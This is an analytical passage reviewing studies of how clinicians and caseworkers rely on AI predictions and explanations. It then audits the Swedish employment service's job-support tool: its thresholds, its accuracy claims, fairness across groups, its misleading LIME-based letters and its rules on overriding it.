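Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found in an American trial that explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

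Some cases came with no model, some with a standard model and some with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also received explanations, in the form of coloured patches on the chest X-ray marking the areas that had influenced the model. Without any model, clinicians made the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time. The change from that level was:

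| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanation recovered 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model, before rounding. The margin of error ranged from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanation may have made no difference. The patches often lay on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis, but most clinicians did not take this as a warning.

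The result does not apply directly to a caseworker's screen. A list of features can show that a prediction was based partly on the patient being over 80, a reason a doctor might well object to, but a coloured patch on an X-ray cannot. The participants were also judging written cases online, with no patient to examine and no consequences. The trial is therefore strong evidence against relying on coloured patches as a safeguard, but weaker evidence about lists of reasons.

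In a small study published by Angus Nicolson and colleagues in 2025, sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with an explanation as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the prediction and to 14.3 with the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was small enough to be chance, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them. Since the conditions came one after another, practice may account for part of the gains.

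Explanations can make clinicians more confident without making them much more accurate. In 2024, Tirtha Chanda and colleagues asked 116 dermatologists to diagnose possible melanomas. Seeing a model's prediction raised their accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations raised it only to 73.2%, but the dermatologists became more confident and trusted the model more. In a hospital, higher confidence could lead doctors to stop checking a model that later begins to fail.

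Language models present their reasoning in fluent prose, which may make their errors harder to resist. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half received correct advice from a language model, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The second group scored about 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning. Their training was evidently not enough to make them catch the errors.

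### Results across many experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Performance losses were typical in tasks that required a decision. Whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference.

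People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but when the AI was better, people tended to make its results worse. Grimon and Mills consider their findings consistent with this, because the caseworkers knew the current allegation, which was not available to the model. In the Swedish study, the overrides that worked best were also based on a fact from the meeting.

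An earlier meta-analysis focused on explanations, by Max Schemmer and colleagues in 2022, found that people given a prediction with an explanation did better than people with no AI, but not significantly better than people given the prediction alone. Many experiments in this field use online volunteers on unfamiliar tasks, so the averages may underestimate how much a good explanation helps an experienced caseworker. Even so, these results give an agency no grounds to assume that an explanation will improve decisions.

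### Remedies

The remedy with the most evidence from professionals is to ask staff for their own judgement before they see the model's, which is meant to stop them from adopting its answer without thinking. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this and similar techniques reduced overreliance among online volunteers making choices about food, but the volunteers liked the most effective designs least.

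Results with professionals have been less encouraging. In a 2022 experiment led by Riccardo Fogliato, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with a model's help. Those who had to record their own answer before seeing the model's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. This matches the Douglas County recordings, in which caseworkers who had already decided defended their decisions. Recording an answer first seems to make people more independent of the model, but no better at judging when it is wrong.

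In 2025, Selin Everett and colleagues tested with 70 clinicians whether it matters if they see a language model's opinion before or after giving their own. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than clinicians using ordinary reference tools, who scored 75%. The model alone scored 90%. In both groups, the software also described where the two opinions agreed and disagreed. That comparison may have mattered more than the order, but the trial had no group that used the model without it.

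The job centre's screen could go further and show the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending a referral. It would list the facts that suggest Ana will need help and those that suggest she will find work unaided, and the caseworker would draw the conclusion. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this approach in 2023. The following year, Thao Le and colleagues tested a version of it on online participants judging house prices. Participants who saw the evidence for and against decided more accurately than those who received a recommendation with an explanation. They also relied less on wrong advice, but rejected slightly more good advice.

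The EU employment service could have tested this idea with a small change to its screen. For people with a high rating, the screen listed only features that had raised the risk, so a counsellor who doubted that a degree was a risk factor saw none of the features that had lowered the score. A trial could keep the model and SHAP values the same and randomly assign counsellors to see either that list or one that also included the features that lowered the score.

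Outcome feedback means telling staff what happened to the people they made decisions about. Wan and colleagues recommend it because the counsellors they studied never learned whether they or the model had been right. In a 2024 study of laypeople online, Daehwan Ahn and colleagues found that feedback raised trust in a model more reliably than explanations did, but that neither had much effect on participants' performance.

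| Remedy | Professionals who have tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | Veterinary radiologists, clinicians, child-welfare teams | Less agreement with the model, but no clear gain in accuracy |
| Evidence for and against each option | Clinicians, in the form of a written comparison | Better than ordinary reference tools, but the trial did not isolate the effect of the comparison |
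| Outcome feedback | None in these experiments | More trust among online participants, little change in performance |

Feedback to individual caseworkers would be slow and unreliable. A Swedish caseworker in Rambjer's data made about 150 decisions in a year and overrode about 20. If 60% of those 20 people find work, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so a good caseworker could easily look bad by chance. Feedback for a whole office, sorted by the reason for the override, would be much more reliable. It could show staff that people with a job offer usually do well without support, and that people who turn down support often do badly. An agency could send these figures to half of its offices, chosen at random, and check a year later whether overrides there had improved.

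## Auditing a system in use: the Swedish job-support tool

Rambjer studied Swedish caseworkers' overrides of a tool that outside researchers have described in unusual detail. An auditor can therefore use published documents to examine what the tool decides, what its accuracy figures mean, whether its explanations match its calculation, and who can change the result.

### How the tool sorts jobseekers

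The tool determines who gets a place on Prepare and Match (Rusta och matcha), a programme in which jobseekers choose a private provider to train or coach them. According to IFAU's *Rusta och matcha* (2024), a report from the state institute that evaluates labour market policy, four parties agreed in 2019 to build a system in which these providers help people find work. The government also told the employment service to develop a statistical tool that would make assessments more uniform and accurate.

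The programme started in 2020 and went nationwide in 2021. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, examined the version of the tool that was in use until spring 2023. They read agency documents and interviewed 15 managers, strategists and caseworkers, but the agency refused them access to the model. The tool works in two stages:

1. A neural network estimates the person's chance of having a job within six months. Analysts trained it on 1.1 million profiles from a ten-year period, each describing one jobseeker at one moment. Its 26 variables include age, sex, education, country of birth, disability and past unemployment, as well as the unemployment rate and median income in the person's postal area.
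2. A separate rule combines this job chance with the length of the person's current unemployment, which the network does not fully take into account. The rule sorts people into "too near the job market", who search mostly on their own, "suitable" for the programme, and "too far from the job market", who need more intensive help.

The researchers give examples from an early set of thresholds:

| Estimated job chance | Time unemployed | Outcome |
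|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 weeks | Too near |
| 50% | 500 days | Suitable |
| 45% | Long-term | Too far |

A person with a 45% chance of finding a job can therefore be "too far" while another with a 40% chance is "too near", so the labels don't depend only on that chance. They also depend on the agency's needs, because managers set the thresholds partly to meet budgets and targets for the number of participants.

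Managers adjust the thresholds from time to time. Rambjer reports that until 7 September 2022, the tool recommended searching alone to anyone with a score above 0.2 in the first 250 days of unemployment. From 8 September, the score required for that recommendation began to rise after 180 days. Someone 200 days into unemployment with a score just above 0.2 would have had to search alone on 7 September but would have qualified for the programme on 8 September.

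Near a threshold, the tool also reversed some recommendations at random so that researchers could measure the programme's effects. Egebark, Laun and colleagues (2024) used this design to evaluate the programme in *En effektutvärdering av arbetsförmedling med fristående leverantörer*. The design is a sound way to learn whether support works. But if the people affected received the standard letter, it listed personal factors as the reason for a decision that was made at random.

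### What 68% accuracy means

The agency counted a recommendation as correct if the tool judged a person too near the job market and they had a job six months later. It also counted one as correct if the tool judged a person suitable or too far and they had no job. These are the results that Berman and colleagues collected from the agency's reports:

| Method | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|
| Random recommendations | 57% |
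| Linear model | 66% |
| The tool, with its neural network | 68% |
| Small decision tree with six linear models | 74% |
| Saying that everyone needs support | 82% |

The last rule scores highest because it predicts that every jobseeker will have no job after six months, which was true of 82% of those in the test. But it is useless for choosing whom to support, since it makes the same prediction for everyone.

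The tool could not copy that rule because its thresholds limited how many people it could put in the two categories that count as needing support. The agency's figures reveal roughly where the limit was. If a random method puts a share q of people in those categories, its accuracy is

0.82q + 0.18(1 − q)

This equals 57% when q is about 61%. With that limit, an accuracy of 68% implies roughly the following for every 1,000 jobseekers:

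| | No job after six months | Job after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Tool says the person needs support (610) | 555 | 55 |
| Tool says "too near" (390) | 265 | 125 |

Even a perfect model would get only 79% under this limit. It would fill all 610 places in the two categories with people who stay out of work and correctly leave out the 180 who find jobs, but it would also have to leave out 210 people who need support. The tool's result should therefore be judged on a range from 57% to 79%, and it falls halfway between them. The table also shows that about two in three people labelled "too near the job market" had no job six months later, so the label is a weak sign that someone will soon find work.

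*Too Far Away from the Job Market* notes that the agency tested the models under the same volume limits. The 66%, 68% and 74% can therefore be compared with one another, but not with the 82%.

The comparison between the readable models and the black box is imperfect because they predict different outcomes. Both readable models predict how long a person will be unemployed, while the network predicts whether they will have a job within six months. The linear model also uses only ten factors. The 74% comes from an agency study of how time since registration affects accuracy, so the small tree may have done better because it used that information well. An auditor can conclude that the network gained about two points over a much simpler model, and that by 2021 the agency had a readable alternative with a higher score on its own measure. That was a good reason to test that alternative and the network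 on the same task.

The outcome data are also weak. When staff checked case files by hand, 20–25% contained a note that the person had found work or started full-time studies, although the agency's register showed neither. If the data used to test accuracy had the same gaps, the test counted some correct "too near" recommendations as mistakes and some needless offers of support as successes.

It is also unclear whether the 68% accuracy applies to people who have just registered. In Rambjer's data from 2022, more than half of jobseekers could expect full-time work within six months, whereas 18% of people in the agency's test had a job of any kind. Rambjer used payroll records and excluded young people and many people with a history of long unemployment, which probably explains much of the gap. Accuracy could be quite different in a population where most people find work.

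The test also merged "suitable" and "too far" into one category. If the tool wrongly judged someone too far from the job market and refused them the programme, the test counted this as correct as long as the person stayed out of work. Berman and colleagues found no published results on how well the tool separates the two groups or on its calibration.

### Differences between groups

The accuracy for each group looks reassuring only until one compares it with random recommendations:

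| Group | Accuracy | Random baseline | Judged to need support, among people with no job after six months | Judged to need support, among people with a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With disabilities | 81% | 80% | 87% | about 79% |
| Without disabilities | 64% | 52% | 62% | about 28% |
| Born abroad | 73% | 67% | 76% | about 48% |
| Born in Sweden | 61% | 48% | 54% | about 20% |
| Over 50 | 71% | 60% | 72% | about 32% |
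| Youth | 56% | 44% | 47% | about 19% |
| Women | 68% | 57% | 67% | about 26% |
| Men | 67% | 56% | 67% | about 32% |

The tool is most accurate for people with disabilities, but for this group it is only one point better than chance. It classifies nearly all of them as needing support, whether or not they will find a job. Among young people, it misses more than half of those who stay out of work.

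Berman and colleagues consider the tool fair between women and men, but not across age groups or between people with and without disabilities. Some difference is to be expected because the groups stay unemployed at different rates. Berman and colleagues suggest that the software could warn caseworkers about its low accuracy for young people, but the agency gave neither caseworkers nor jobseekers any accuracy figures.

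The rates in the last column of the table are estimates. The agency had not published them, and when the researchers asked for more detail, it replied that it had not saved the original data. The researchers therefore calculated the rates from rounded figures, which leaves a margin of error of three to seven points. Auditors would not have to estimate such rates if agencies kept their test data.

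### The list of reasons

Caseworkers saw the recommendation with a ranked list of ten factors. Jobseekers who got a place received a letter listing the top four, such as "your unemployment history" and "your city of residence". People the agency refused got a written explanation only if they asked for one.

Neither list gave values or showed whether a factor had raised or lowered the person's chance. LIME, which ranked the factors, computes a direction for each one. The agency used LIME's numbers to order the factors but left out their signs, so it could have shown the direction without changing the model.

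The software always put length of unemployment first rather than using LIME to choose the top factor, even though the letter introduced the list with the words "in your case". This was often misleading, because the longer someone has been unemployed, the less an extra month affects the decision.

Accounts differ on when caseworkers began to see the list. Rambjer describes it as new in 2023, but Berman and colleagues describe it as part of the earlier version and quote a letter from the agency's training material. The list probably existed before 2023, in which case the caseworkers in Rambjer's data had at least this weak form of explanation.

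*Too Far Away from the Job Market* shows how such a list can make a disadvantage look like an advantage. A 50-year-old has been unemployed for two weeks. The network estimates a 40% chance of finding a job. Age lowered that estimate considerably, but at two weeks it is still high enough for the verdict "too near the job market". LIME ranks age highly because it strongly affected the estimate, so the letter lists age among the factors that contributed to the assessment. The 50-year-old will conclude that the agency considers 50 a good age for finding work.

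The error comes from explaining one stage of the calculation as if it were the whole. LIME explained the network's estimate of the job chance, but the letter was about the final category, which also depends on the length of unemployment. In this case, the estimate and the length of unemployment had opposite effects on the category, so even a perfectly faithful LIME list would have produced the same misleading letter.

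A reader of the letter could also take "near the job market" to refer to geography. The wording suggested that the agency had considered whether the programme would suit the person, but the tool estimates only the person's chance of finding a job. Swedish law requires agencies to give clear reasons for decisions that significantly affect someone, and Berman and colleagues doubt that these letters met the requirement.

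### Who could change a decision

Caseworkers formally made the decisions, but they were instructed to follow the tool's recommendation in most cases and not to change the wording of the letter. If the tool recommended refusing someone the programme and the caseworker disagreed, the caseworker had to ask a special unit for permission to overrule it. The unit rarely agreed, and some caseworkers were reluctant to ask.

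According to Rambjer's figures, the tool made about 124,000 recommendations in 2022 to search alone or get intensive support, and none led to a place on the programme. Where caseworkers needed no permission, they readily departed from the tool, changing 4,034 of its 5,477 recommendations for intensive support to searching alone. The permission rule therefore did much more to restrict entry to the programme than to make caseworkers follow the tool.

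Caseworkers could also correct a person's details and rerun the tool without needing permission. About 5% of reruns at a first meeting changed the recommendation. This was a safeguard, but jobseekers could use it only if they noticed an error, and a letter without values did not help them do so.

Staff found the tool hard to understand. One caseworker told researchers, "One cannot really figure out why one got that decision." Another called it a black box. A strategist said that officials could list the inputs but not explain a particular decision. In the agency's own interviews, some caseworkers were frustrated that they were not in control of their cases.

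The agency responded with an internal guide to how the model works. According to the guide, having less education or living in a municipality with high unemployment puts a person further from the job market. Such rules are easy to remember, but they may not hold for every prediction a neural network makes, so a caseworker who repeats one to a jobseeker may be wrong about that person.

The agency had some evidence for trusting statistics over caseworkers. It asked caseworkers to predict how long people would be unemployed and compared their answers with the simple linear model's. The model identified about 60% of the people who went on to be unemployed for a long time, while caseworkers identified about 10%. But the model also wrongly flagged about 15% of the others, compared with 3% for caseworkers. The two did not clearly differ in predicting shorter periods. Adding caseworkers' ratings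 of a person's motivation and skills did not make the model more accurate.

This supports using a model to predict long unemployment, but the test used the readable model. It also compared predictions, not decisions about who should get the programme. Rambjer later found that overrides slightly lowered employment on average, although some kinds worked well. That finding is more relevant to the permission rule.

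### What a readable model would cure

Replacing the neural network would have removed only some of these faults:

| Fault | Would a readable model cure it? | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can follow how the network reaches a job chance | Yes | None |
| LIME's ranking may not match the network | Yes, because the agency would no longer need LIME | Test each factor by rerunning the network |
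| Letters give no values or directions | No | Change the template |
| Length of unemployment always comes first | No | Change the template |
| Age appears as a reason for "near" when it counted against it | Only if the model also includes length of unemployment | Explain the two stages separately |
| Thresholds and volume goals are hidden | No | Publish them |
| Caseworkers need permission to override a refusal | No | Change the rule |

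The second stage of the tool was already easy to understand. It has two inputs, and each always works in the same direction. Longer unemployment and a lower chance of finding a job both lead the tool to rate a person as further from the job market. The agency could have explained this rule at any time without changing the network.

A job chance that barely reflects how long a person has been unemployed is strange. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* compares it to a dementia risk calculated without the patient's age. A letter that gave the 50-year-old a job chance of 40% could therefore mislead in a new way. The paper recommends adding length of unemployment to the model, so that one number determines the category.

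Until then, it suggests a letter that mentions only the need for support. The agency would explain that a statistical tool estimates this need from many factors, that its current enrolment criteria divide people into three categories, which category the person is in, and that the caseworker agrees. The list of factors would disappear, because LIME is too unreliable for an official letter. Adapted to the 50-year-old, with one statement about age that the agency has confirmed by rerunning the network, the letter could read:

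> I have decided not to offer you a place on Prepare and Match at present. A statistical tool estimated your need for support from your details and the two weeks you have been unemployed. We divide people into three groups by this estimate, and we set the limits between them partly by how many people we can enrol. You are in the group with the least need, mainly because you have been unemployed for a short time. Your age, 50, raised your estimated need, but not enough to change your group. I agree with the assessment. If any of these facts are wrong, you can contact me and I will run the assessment again.

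With a linear model, the agency could show the whole sum. In the paper's invented example, good job prospects in the jobseeker's area take 3 points off the need for support, long unemployment adds 5, and looking for part-time work adds 2. The total is 4, which is within the range for the programme. The jobseeker can check the addition and dispute any of the three facts.

### The agency's reasons

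The agency told Berman and colleagues that it kept the model's details secret to stop people from manipulating their data and to protect the model against cyberattacks. The first concern has some substance, because jobseekers supply their own education, work experience and preferred hours, and Rambjer notes that the agency could not verify such entries. Someone who knew the weights could adjust their answers to get a place. This is a reason to withhold the weights from applicants, but not from auditors bound by confidentiality. It also does not justify hiding the existence of thresholds, since applicants cannot change those through their answers.

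The agency also left out jobseekers' own views. A manager explained that a good assessment should rest on "actual data that we actually know" and not on what people say when asked. In Denmark's decision tree, however, jobseekers' own estimates of how long they would be unemployed were the strongest predictor. Jobseekers who want a place could exaggerate, but the Swedish agency could have measured how much accuracy their answers added.

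Berman and colleagues suggest that the agency may have withheld the job chance because very low figures could discourage people. This worry seems reasonable given the effects of Denmark's on-screen warnings. Showing broad categories, or giving figures only to those who ask, would reduce the risk without leaving everyone uninformed.

Cost probably mattered too. The government wanted a more efficient service, and the agency expected that faster or fully automatic assessments could save money. Technical limits also shaped the model. Rambjer reports that the analysts could use only variables from a single database, so the network relied heavily on postal areas and could barely distinguish between neighbours.

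### Changes since April 2023

The agency introduced a new model in April 2023, along with the second version of the programme. It did so partly because the old model performed poorly. According to Rambjer, three things changed:

- The model now includes length of unemployment as an input, and analysts trained it on everyone registered instead of only on new registrants.
- Its accuracy is 74.9% by the agency's measure, with the same random baseline of 57%.
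- Caseworkers can override any recommendation, in either direction, without permission.

If the share of people without a job and the volume limit were the same as before, the new model would wrongly judge about 20 people in 1,000 to need support, down from 55. It would still miss about 230 who stay out of work, down from 265, and the volume limit alone accounts for 210 of those. The new model's accuracy is less than one percentage point above the 74% that the small tree with six linear models had already reached, which is consistent with length of unemployment being the important missing variable.

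Now that length of unemployment is included, a ranking of factors can describe the full estimate, which should prevent mistakes like the one in the 50-year-old's letter from arising in the same way. Whether a letter also gives each factor's value and direction depends on the template. The new override rule removes the most serious obstacle for caseworkers by letting them give someone a place because of a fact the model lacks.

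Volume goals remained in the new version. In February 2024, the Swedish trade newsletter *Werket månadsrapport* reported on the effect of a target of 50,000 participants (Elmqvist, 2024). A jobseeker's result may therefore still depend on how many places the agency wants to fill.

Rambjer described the 2023 version as current in October 2025. Someone auditing the tool in December 2026 cannot yet rely on the EU's AI Act, because its duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect. They would have to ask the agency for the current thresholds, the letter template, calibration results and error rates for each group, with "suitable" and "too far" counted separately.
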